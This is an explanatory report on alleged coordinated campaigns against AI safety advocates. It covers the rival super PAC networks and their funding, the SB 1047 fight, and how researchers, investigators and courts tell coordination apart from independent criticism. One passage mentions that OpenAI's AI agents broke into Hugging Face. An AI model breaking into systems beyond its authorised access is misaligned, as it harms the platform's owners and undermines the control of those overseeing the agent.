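# Alleged coordinated campaigns against AI safety advocates, and the evidence needed to establish them

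## Who the AI safety advocates are and who opposes them

AI safety advocates are people and groups who call for research, rules or delay because they think advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm. Since 2022 they have gained influence with governments and attracted opponents. Many advocates say that hostile press articles, online attacks and official actions against them came from an organised effort rather than from critics acting on their own. Their opponents say that AI safety advocacy is itself a paid campaign. Most of the people involved work in the United States, and many know each other. Judging either claim requires knowing who pays whom and which groups must disclose these payments by law.

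### The advocates and their funders

Some AI safety advocates ask only that companies test their most powerful systems and publish the results, while others want governments to halt the development of such systems. The advocates include academic scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and now warn about more powerful AI. Research nonprofits, campaign groups and many people who work at AI companies are also among them.

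Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is partly an AI safety advocate. When it made its first large political donation, Anthropic (2026) cited the use of AI in cyberattacks, its possible use in making weapons, and the danger of systems acting against their users' intentions. Anthropic also sells AI and competes with OpenAI, so its opponents can always say that it has a commercial reason for the rules it supports.

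Not every critic of the AI industry is a safety advocate. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, sorts the field into six camps. One, the "AI Populists", objects to who controls the technology rather than to the technology itself. Election trackers tend to label both populist and safety committees "pro-safety", which makes the safety camp look larger than it is.

Much of the advocates' early money came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its donors commonly rank causes by the size of the problem, how much progress extra money could buy, and how many people already work on it. In the mid-2010s, AI catastrophe ranked high by these criteria because the possible harm was enormous and hardly anyone was funding research on it. The largest of these donors was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself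 Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began funding work on AI risk in 2015, and in 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Over the following years, Open Philanthropy funded research institutes, training programmes and policy groups.

Some groups still depend heavily on Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from it. Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The next round of money may come from the AI companies' own shares. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic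 and OpenAI list on the stock market.

### The 2024 fight over SB 1047

Relations between the advocates and much of the technology industry broke down over a California bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored it. By that summer the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to keep the ability to shut a model down.

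Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (often written a16z) warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their software. The bill then required developers to certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so a developer would not have risked prison for an honest mistake. Wiener called the jail claim false, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, later listed it among misrepresentations of the bill. Amendments in August 2024 removed the perjury clause, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

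Each side complained about the other's lobbying. Supporters of the bill said that investors had frightened founders with an invented threat to protect their own portfolios. Opponents said that a small circle of "doomers" with effective altruist money had tried to write the law for everyone else. They also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that stood to sell safety testing. Hendrycks then gave up his stake.

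Alliance for the Future, a small Washington nonprofit led by Brian Chau, campaigned against the bill. It started in early 2024 to resist what it regarded as panic about AI. Unlike political committees, nonprofits of this kind don't have to publish their donors, so its funding is not on the public record. Gage lists an Alliance for a Better Future that spent money on Republican Senate candidates in 2026, but the similar name is not evidence that the two groups are linked.

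### The industry's political network

The argument continued after the veto because other states took up their own bills. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected. That August, a group of investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must disclose their donors and may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

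Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*, described the Leading the Future network's plan to spend $100 million supporting friendly politicians in both parties and opposing unfriendly ones. The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Vlasto runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, the head of a conservative consulting firm. At the launch, the two men said they were up against "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and called their own side the "counterforce".

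Leading the Future's main committee passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, compiles from federal records, shows that the main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Four people gave $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each.

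Much less is public about Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm. It is a dark-money group, a politically active nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. It runs advertisements about policy, not candidates, and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on them in its first months. Moffatt and Vlasto said the campaign would challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

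Innovation Council Action has a different political base from Leading the Future, whose gifts to Democrats the White House reportedly disliked. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, launched the group in March 2026 to back only the president's AI agenda. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) gives the group's promised budget in its headline. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI and opposes most regulation of it, endorsed the group.

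The $100 million does not appear in election records. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that an officer of the group filed to dissolve it in April, withdrew the filing eleven minutes later, and closed a related political committee the next day. In November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that there was still no record of election spending. It also reported that a company filing in Utah named three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm that Sacks founded. Craft replied that it is neither a donor nor involved, and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Innovation Council Action's funders are not publicly known.

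### Public First and the totals on both sides

Safety advocates built a network with the same structure. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First Action in late 2025. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), they did so to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action is a nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs: Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans), and Public First (bipartisan). The super PACs must name their donors but Public First Action does not have to, so it is a dark-money group in the same sense as Build American AI.

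If such a nonprofit buys advertisements for or against a federal candidate, or gives to a super PAC, federal records will show the payment but not where the nonprofit got the money.

For this reason, the totals the organisations announce are much higher than those in federal filings. Leading the Future and its affiliates told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. By the spring of 2026 the figure was more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's federal committees, counts $80.8 million in contributions. The other $60 million or so may have gone to Build American AI and to committees that report only to individual states, or some of it may have been pledges. The announced totals hint at pledges, because the main committee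 alone took in $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, and adding that to $125 million gives $150 million, not $140 million.

On the other side, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million three weeks later, bringing the total above $100 million. Only a fraction of this appears in the super PACs' filings. Jobs and Democracy, the largest of the three, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, and Transformer traces about $15.4 million of that to Public First Action. A voter who looks up who paid for a Jobs and Democracy advertisement will therefore mostly find Public First Action's name rather than the names of its donors.

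Anthropic has now given Public First Action $40 million, and Anthropic (2026) states that none of the money may be used to influence the election of any candidate. If Public First Action has kept to that condition, the millions it sent to its super PACs came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. The condition matters less than it seems to, however, because a gift that covers a group's policy work frees other money for elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, neither party mentioned the restriction at first, even as several news outlets reported that Anthropic's money would fund the super PACs. Anthropic's staff have also given to the super PACs directly, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Transformer lists as giving $1 million.

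In July 2026, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* described the safety groups as "far behind industry fundraising". The gap has since narrowed to about $140 million for the industry against $100 million for the safety groups, by the organisations' own figures. But safety and populist super PACs together spent more on candidates in the 2026 elections, $44.4 million to the industry's $27.9 million by Gage's count. Citation Needed puts spending by Leading the Future alone at $37.6 million, so the margin varies by source.

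The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, more than two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries. Bores lost. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support.

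Some observers see little difference between the networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's donations together with those of Brockman, Andreessen and others, for a total of more than $180 million that a handful of companies and wealthy people spent to shape the rules for their own industry.

### False, interested or coordinated

People in these disputes often conflate three accusations: that a criticism is false, that its author has an interest in making it, and that several critics coordinated. Any one can be true without the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

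Whether a criticism is false depends on the facts, not on whether the critic has a stake in the matter. The text of SB 1047 and the definition of perjury are enough to show that the jail claim was wrong as stated.

Establishing an interest requires records of money, ownership or employment, and there are many for both sides. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, and pays for a campaign against strict AI laws. Anthropic pays for a campaign in favour of AI laws, and Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics think those laws would suit Anthropic's business. These interests give readers good reason to check what either company says, but they don't show that Andreessen Horowitz is wrong about state regulation or that Anthropic is wrong about catastrophic risk.

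Coordination is the hardest of the three to prove because it requires evidence of contact between people, such as messages, contracts, payments, instructions or a shared draft. A common interest is not enough, since investors who stand to lose from the same bill will tend to make the same complaint without speaking to each other. The Utah filing on Innovation Council Action is better evidence because it lists two of Sacks's colleagues as board members of a group that, as Hashim observed, repeats Sacks's warnings about "regulatory capture". But it does not show that Sacks directs what the group publishes, and Hashim reported no message or payment that would show it.

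Coordination need not be secret or improper. More than a hundred start-ups openly coordinated against SB 1047 by signing Y Combinator's letter under their own names. The number of signatures does not affect whether the letter described the bill correctly.

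## What evidence separates a coordinated campaign from independent criticism

Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047 listed its signatories, so their coordination was public. Most disputes over hostile coverage of AI safety advocates have no such list, so outsiders who see similar articles or posts appear around the same time have to infer what produced them.

### Five explanations for similar criticism

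Independent critics reach and publish their views without contact, payment or direction. Their views may still look alike because people who read the same papers tend to notice the same weaknesses. A shared trigger, such as the introduction of a bill, can also prompt many people to speak at once without any agreement between them. In an open alliance, groups that share aims cooperate publicly under their own names, as the start-ups did.

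In undisclosed payment, a sponsor pays a speaker to spread a message without the audience knowing. In covert direction, a hidden organiser decides what apparently separate speakers say or when they say it. Either can occur without the other. A company may pay a commentator who would have said the same thing for nothing, and a hidden organiser may direct volunteers. Both can serve astroturfing, which means making a paid or organised effort look like spontaneous public opinion.

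Each explanation predicts somewhat different evidence:

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Money | Infrastructure | Internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent criticism | Spread over weeks or months | Similar arguments in different words | No payment for the criticism | Separate accounts and tools | No contact about the criticism |
| Common trigger | A burst soon after a public event, then a decline | Quotations from the same news story, with varied comment | No payment for the criticism | Separate accounts that link to the same story | Reactions to the event, but no plan that predates it |
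| Open alliance | An announced date | A shared letter or slogan | Costs that members share openly | A joint website under real names | Drafts and invitations that match the public account |
| Undisclosed payment | Clusters around contract dates | The same talking points in each speaker's own style | Fees unknown to the audience | Tracked links that count each speaker's results | Contracts, briefs and invoices |
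| Covert direction | Repeated synchrony, even on quiet news days | Near-identical text, sometimes with the same mistakes | Wages or fees through intermediaries, or none | Shared servers, software or account managers | Instructions, schedules and approvals |

Anyone can collect evidence on timing and wording, but it fits several explanations about equally well. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) reports that 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram carried 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts on 13 June 2025, the first day of a war between Iran and Israel. That was ten times the number on a typical day that summer. The paper also reports that one in ten forwarded posts moved from one channel to another within about two minutes. The war and Telegram's forwarding button are enough to explain these patterns without coordination.

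Internal records distinguish a coordinated campaign from independent criticism much better than public evidence does. A schedule of posts drawn up before the event that supposedly prompted them would almost be enough on its own to rule out critics reacting independently to that event. Outsiders rarely see such records, so they usually have to argue from the weaker public evidence and need a way to judge its strength.

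A wave of criticism can be partly coordinated and partly independent. An organiser may wait for a real event and add paid posts to the sincere ones, and some people who repeat the paid message will believe it. Proof that ten accounts followed instructions is therefore weak evidence that the other thousand in the same wave did.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is true. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

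Suppose fifty accounts attack an AI safety group on the same afternoon, a few hours after a big news event. The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the posts, an investigator puts the odds of covert direction rather than a common trigger at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A hidden organiser would probably exploit the news, so the investigator gives such a burst a probability of 0.8 under covert direction. But big events often produce bursts without an organiser, so the investigator gives it a probability of 0.6 under a common trigger.

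The investigator then finds that the links in the posts contain the same hidden identifying code. The probability of sharing such a code would be about 0.5 for directed accounts and 0.005 for unconnected ones.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of covert direction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1/9 = 0.111 | 10% |
| Burst after a news event | 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 | 0.148 | 13% |
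| Shared hidden identifier | 0.5 / 0.005 = 100 | 14.8 | 94% |

The identifier raises the probability of coordination a great deal, while the burst barely changes it, because the burst is expected under both explanations and the identifier under only one. The result also depends on the starting odds. An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 99 would end at 57% on the same evidence.

The result depends most on the 0.005, and a real investigator could easily get that number wrong. If the code came from a commercial scheduling tool shared by one in ten groups of unconnected posters, the ratio would fall from 100 to 5 and the final probability from 94% to 43%.

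Investigators who assume that a shared posting app means a shared sponsor can mistake separate campaigns for one. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) examined 43 influence operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, when each tweet carried the name of the app that had posted it. A family of 48 apps, all with names beginning with "erased", appeared in 12 unrelated campaigns, from Serbia to Honduras. Pote and colleagues concluded that different clients had probably rented the same posting service. Some of the other apps had names that imitated Twitter's own, so operators can also fake an identifier. X (formerly Twitter) has since removed the app data.

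The example also leaves out undisclosed payment. A sponsor who pays fifty commentators and lets them write what they like might put the same code in all their links to count the visitors they bring. The shared code would be strong evidence that the commentators were not just reacting independently to the same event, but it would not show whether the sponsor told them what to write or only paid them.

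### Why correlated evidence cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the two ratios in the example is valid only if, under each explanation, a burst doesn't change the probability of a shared identifier. Evidence about online posts often doesn't meet this condition.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fifty posts also use the same unusual phrase and link to the same article. Each of these has a probability of 0.9 under covert direction and 0.3 under a common trigger, a ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds after the burst by both ratios gives 0.148 × 3 × 3 = 1.33, or a 57% probability of covert direction. But if the phrase is the article's headline, people who repeat it will nearly always link to the article, whether or not anyone told them to. Once the investigator knows about the phrase, the link has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, so its ratio is 1. The correct odds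 are 0.148 × 3 × 1 = 0.44, or 31%.

The likelihood ratio for a second piece of evidence has to use the probability of that evidence given the first. Counting ten articles as ten separate pieces of evidence when nine of them draw on the tenth ignores this dependence.

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) measured how far pairs of Twitter accounts overlapped in the posts they retweeted, the hashtags they used and the links they shared. For each kind of overlap, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing at least that much by chance. Multiplying the p-values together ranked accounts from known campaigns somewhat better than using only the most suspicious overlap. But they warned that the three kinds of overlap are not independent, so the product is not a true probability. An investigator can use it to decide which accounts to look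 at first, but not to claim that "the chance that these accounts are innocent is one in a million".

### How researchers detect coordination

Most detection methods look for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at nearly the same time. The researcher chooses an action, such as posting a link, a time window and a minimum number of repetitions. Software then connects any two accounts that performed the same action within the window at least that many times. Two strangers may happen to share a link in the same minute once, but chance is a poor explanation if they do it with dozens of different links.

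*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this approach on campaigns whose members had already been identified. The researchers assembled 46 campaigns, almost all from Twitter's archive of the operations it had removed, and analysed the 33 that had produced at least 50,000 tweets. They expected hired posters to save effort by copying and pasting, running several accounts at once and keeping office hours, because an organiser cannot easily check how hard each one works.

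One study connected two accounts if both posted the same text within one minute, or if both retweeted the same message within one minute at least ten times. On average, these rules caught 74% of the accounts in a campaign.

A method for catching campaign accounts is useful only if it rarely flags ordinary ones. For six cases, Schoch and colleagues built comparison groups of ordinary users in the target country who tweeted about as often as the campaign accounts, including some who used the same hashtags at the same time. In the American case, the method caught more than 80% of the accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. Accounts in a German campaign in which people openly urged each other to get vaccinated looked much like those of ordinary users. Linking accounts because one retweeted the other produced the most false alarms, since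 people retweet what they like unprompted.

Even with an error rate of 1%, most flagged accounts can be innocent if campaign accounts are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 accounts discussing a topic belong to a campaign. A method with the American figures would flag 80 of those 100, along with 999 of the 99,900 ordinary accounts, so about 93% of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

The 74% may also be circular. Twitter did not say exactly how it found the campaigns, and if it looked for synchronised posts, a method that does the same was bound to do well. To guard against this, Schoch and colleagues included one campaign whose account names investigators had found on agents' laptops, an attempt by South Korea's secret service to influence the 2012 elections. Other campaigns in the Twitter archive fit the pattern less well. According to *Inductive detection of influence operations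 via graph learning*, early Chinese and Iranian operations showed little or no near-simultaneous link sharing compared with ordinary accounts, and only later ones adopted it.

Comparison groups have since overturned at least one prominent finding. In 2023 Wang and colleagues reported, in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, that thirteen states' covert accounts were working with each other. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the analysis using ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time as a comparison group. Accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, for example, had seemed specially connected to Qatar's, but their retweets of each other were no more suspicious than those of the ordinary users. In 197 tests across pairs of states and types of behaviour, Pantè and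 colleagues found no statistically significant sign of cooperation.

Very active accounts need a different correction, because two people who each share hundreds of popular posts will overlap heavily by chance. Silva and colleagues estimated how much overlap to expect given how active the accounts were and how popular the content they shared was. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity score, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fixed cut-off would have treated them alike. But chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

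Even with this correction, the results were uneven. Silva and colleagues measured how often the method ranked a campaign account as more suspicious than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best version averaged about 0.75 over nine campaigns, but most versions did worse than guessing on one Iranian campaign. They also noted that the method doesn't account for topics or communities, so some of the overlap it finds may reflect shared interests.

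These methods also pick up coordination that nobody is hiding. Starting with accounts that shared stories fact-checkers had criticised, Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, looked for the most tightly coordinated groups. They found 19 networks, in which connected accounts had shared at least 23 of the same links within a minute of each other. One was a Czech influence operation run through anonymous pages. Others were media groups promoting their own news stories, gambling advertisers and people sharing memes about politicians. In both the influence operation and the media groups, every account shared everything, so Rogers and Righetti could tell them apart only by looking at who ran the accounts and what they disclosed. The network of the Daily Wire, an American media company, fell in between because it included pages that had grassroots-sounding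 names and did not disclose their link to the company.

#### What AI-written text has changed

Language models can now reword a message for each account at almost no cost. To test the effect, Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a language model to write fictional campaigns and inserted them into their collection of real Telegram posts, so they knew which channels were part of a campaign. They used the same accuracy scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

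A search for identical text found every campaign that copied its posts, but its score fell to 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel posted its own paraphrase. A search for synchronised posts scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but only 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, even across Russian and English, as long as each channel posted the message four times a day. When the channels posted a vague claim only once a day, the ten most suspicious channels included at most one real member of the campaign.

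Lowering the threshold to catch 80% of the members of the campaign that was hardest to detect meant flagging about 17% of the innocent channels. The error rate was 30% for channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones, although some of these groups were small. Channels that relay the same sources as each other were the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Many people who argue about AI policy also follow the same few writers and link to the same posts, so a sensitive detector would probably find "campaigns" among both the safety advocates and their critics.

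A search that finds no copied text is now only weak evidence against covert direction, because a competent organiser would paraphrase. Copied text is still evidence for covert direction, and careless organisers remain common. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes copied text and concentrated retweeting as among the most persistent tactics. Other researchers look for habits that are harder to disguise. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025), which covers 11.2 million posts, relies on regular patterns in how fast and how often pages share links, because an organiser can easily change the timing of a post.

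Campaigns that use real people are even harder to identify. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated and ordinary accounts differed less in some Venezuelan and Ugandan operations than in others, and notes that some campaigns employ people to post. A paid influencer has a genuine account, a history and a personal style, so a contract is much better evidence of this kind of campaign than any pattern in the posts.

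### Why detection does not identify the organiser

Attribution means identifying who ran or paid for an activity, which is separate from showing that it took place. *Just the tip of the iceberg?* (Milzner, Thiele and Gong, 2025) reviews 83 studies of coordinated manipulation on social media and concludes that linking online campaigns to offline actors remains difficult. One reason is that organisers usually hire someone else. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026), they can hire human trolls from private companies and buy fake accounts from networks that specialise in them. Tracing the accounts then leads to a contractor, who may have many clients.

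In Germany, researchers found Facebook accounts sharing links in a coordinated way to support the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), but could not verify who was behind it. Rogers and Righetti describe related work which found that the same people administered many of the party's fan groups, and that an AfD politician was among the administrators of one of the largest groups outside the party's official pages. This public evidence links that group to a member of the party, but does not show whether the party's leaders asked for it.

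Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, propose that a campaign's scale, the care taken over its content and the quality of its disguise all give clues about who organised it. A large, polished campaign suggests an organiser with money, and an elaborate disguise suggests one with a reputation to lose. Polish is becoming weaker evidence as language models make good writing easier to produce. These clues also indicate only what kind of organiser to look for, which helps little in a dispute between two well-funded camps. Content that favours a group doesn't prove that the group organised the campaign, since someone who wanted to embarrass the group could run crude fake accounts in its favour.

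Investigators can sometimes trace a campaign to the organisations behind it. Doppelgänger was an operation that copied the look of Western news sites to spread Russian messages. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) connects it to the Social Design Agency, which appears to have planned the messages, and Structura, which appears to have run the websites. The evidence includes domain names and the software that redirected and counted visitors. One of the tools, Keitaro, is common in ordinary online marketing, so its presence alone would prove little. Even in this well-studied case, DomainTools could not fully establish who in the Russian government gave the orders.

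Professional investigators grade their conclusions by confidence. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) uses a scale from low to high. *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, from the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, distinguishes compelling evidence against a named organisation from mere finger-pointing. Accusations in the AI debate seldom include a confidence level. An accusation of "a coordinated campaign by company X" claims both that the campaign was coordinated and that company X was behind it, and these claims may deserve very different levels of confidence.

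### What courts require: telephones and tobacco

In competition cases, American courts have had to decide when similar behaviour shows an agreement. Under the Sherman Act, companies that independently make the same choice have not conspired, even if customers suffer. In the leading case, customers of four regional telephone companies alleged that all four had obstructed new competitors and that none had tried to enter another's territory.

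In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, customers alleged that companies had agreed to resist newcomers. Souter (2007) wrote for the Supreme Court that "without more, parallel conduct does not suggest conspiracy", so it was not enough even to begin a lawsuit. Each company had its own reason to resist newcomers, so the fact that all of them did so did not show an agreement. The complaint failed even though it quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in another company's territory might make "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right".

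Courts look instead for what lawyers call plus factors. In its summary of the case, the Federalist Society describes a plus factor as evidence that the companies' behaviour would be against their own economic interest unless they had agreed on it. Souter gave an example that both sides accepted, in which several competitors make complex and unprecedented price changes at the very same time, for no other discernible reason.

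Even a long list of plus factors can be weak evidence of a conspiracy. The law firm Severson & Werson summarises a case about three memory-chip makers that all slowed the growth of their production when prices were falling. Samsung moved first and the others followed a month later. The customers listed eight such factors, but the court thought only one pointed even slightly towards a conspiracy, and the claim failed.

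AI investors who all attack the same safety bill are in much the same position as the telephone companies. Rival journalists publishing the same exclusive story at the same minute would be closer to a plus factor, since each would normally gain by being first. That would be good evidence that they had been in contact with each other or with a common source. But the contact might be only an ordinary embargo, where a source gives several reporters a story on condition that they hold it until a set time.

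The Supreme Court's rule has a cost. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the proof of a conspiracy is mostly in the hands of the alleged conspirators, so plaintiffs may be unable to find it until a court orders the documents to be handed over. Outsiders who suspect a covert press campaign are usually worse off. Coordinated criticism is mostly lawful, so there may never be a lawsuit that forces anyone to disclose anything. (Whether officials have punished someone for criticism is a different question, for which American courts have a separate test.)

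The tobacco industry's campaign shows what internal documents can add to public evidence. In December 1953, after studies linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The following month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, promising to support research into smoking and health. The companies signed the statement, so that much of their alliance was public. But the public could not see that the companies' private assessments of the danger differed from what they said, or how closely their lawyers managed some of the research.

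Those facts emerged decades later from leaks and from lawsuits that forced the companies to open their archives. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler relied largely on internal memos, letters and minutes to find that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. Similar press statements alone could not have proved a conspiracy, since every cigarette company had its own reason to deny that cigarettes cause cancer. The documents showed what the executives knew, whom they met and what they agreed to do.

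The tobacco case also shows that, contrary to a common objection, talk of an organised campaign is not always paranoid. The campaign was real and lasted for decades, and people who suspected it early on were right before they could prove it. This does not make every later accusation as likely to be true, but it is a reason to set the starting odds above zero and to ask for documents.

### The evidence from weakest to strongest

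For a charge of covert direction, the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows:

1. *Similar opinions.* Independent critics with the same training or politics often agree.
2. *A burst of criticism after a news event.* A common trigger predicts it almost as well as a hidden organiser does.
3. *A shared interest, funder or board member.* This shows a motive and perhaps a channel for instructions, but not that anyone used it. The Utah filing that names Innovation Council Action's directors belongs here.
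4. *Repeated near-simultaneous posts with the same text or links.* These count for much more if ordinary users interested in the same subject do not show the pattern. They may still come from an open alliance or a media company.
5. *Shared hidden infrastructure,* such as servers, account managers or tracking codes. This makes coincidence unlikely, although the common element may be a supplier.
6. *Contracts and payments for particular posts or articles.* These prove undisclosed payment if the audience was not told. They prove direction only if the sponsor also controlled the content.
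7. *Internal instructions that match what the speakers then published.* An instruction alone may have been a proposal that nobody followed, so the match matters.

The ranking of different types of evidence can change with their quality. An anonymous screenshot of a supposed instruction is weaker evidence than well-documented shared servers, because anyone can forge a screenshot. Sworn testimony from a participant could rank near the top, but it is weaker if the witness has a grudge or a deal to protect.

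### From "funded by" to "directed by"

Both sides in the AI dispute often assume that whoever funds a group also directs it. Funding is weak evidence of direction, because policy groups need money and mostly get it from people who care about the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of covertly directed policy groups have a funder with an interest in the outcome, and so do 60% of independent ones. Finding such a funder then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises the probability that a group is covertly directed from 10% to about 15%.

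Funders also choose groups that already agree with them, so a group's agreement with its funder does not by itself show that the money influenced its position. The order of events can help to show whether it did. If a group held its position for years before the first grant, the grant did not create that position, but suspicion is more reasonable if the group reversed its position soon after the money arrived.

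Payment does not guarantee control, even when the payer wants it. The hired posters whom Schoch and colleagues studied took instructions from an organiser and still cut corners, because close supervision is expensive. A foundation that gives a grant and reads an annual report has far less control. To direct a group, a funder needs something like the right to approve drafts, a list of required talking points or the power to appoint the group's leaders. Anthropic's condition that Public First Action may not spend its money on elections is a documented restriction of this general kind, but it limits how the group uses the money and does not specify what the group says.

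The strongest argument for suspicion is that a funder can influence grantees without giving any instructions. Redwood Research, for example, has an obvious reason to avoid offending Coefficient Giving, and any group that relies on Leading the Future's donors has the same reason to avoid offending them. Searching for messages would not uncover this self-censorship, because nobody needs to send any. Better evidence would be a record of how grantees behave when they disagree with their funder, and whether those who disagree publicly keep their grants. But evidence of this influence would not be enough to show that a funder directed its grantees.

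The tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research funded scientists in two ways. It gave many grants to university scientists on the advice of a scientific board, and some of those scientists published results that the companies disliked. It also paid for "special projects" that the companies' lawyers selected, often with future lawsuits in mind. Correspondence in the tobacco archives showed which scientists were working on the lawyers' projects, which a list of the council's grantees would not have shown.

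## Press coverage of AI safety advocates: disputed articles and systematic studies

Between 2022 and 2024, WIRED, Politico and the Guardian each published an article that AI safety advocates, or people close to them, called a hit piece. Most complaints were about fairness and accuracy, but some people also treated the articles as part of a series, which amounts to claiming they were coordinated.

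### Three disputed articles

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020. She lost the job after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to Time, Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, an essay WIRED published in November 2022, she argued that effective altruism had steered AI research and helped create a race to build harmful systems.

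The funding this argument relies on is documented. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's largest donors, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Both companies built very large language models, which Gebru regards as a source of present harm rather than a defence against future harm.

It is much less clear whether the money caused the race. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Google was building language models for commercial reasons. Effective altruists who objected to the essay mostly disputed this causal claim, saying that people who invest in AI may also pay for safety research without the research serving their investments. A correction could not settle that dispute, because the two sides agree on who paid the money but disagree about its effects.

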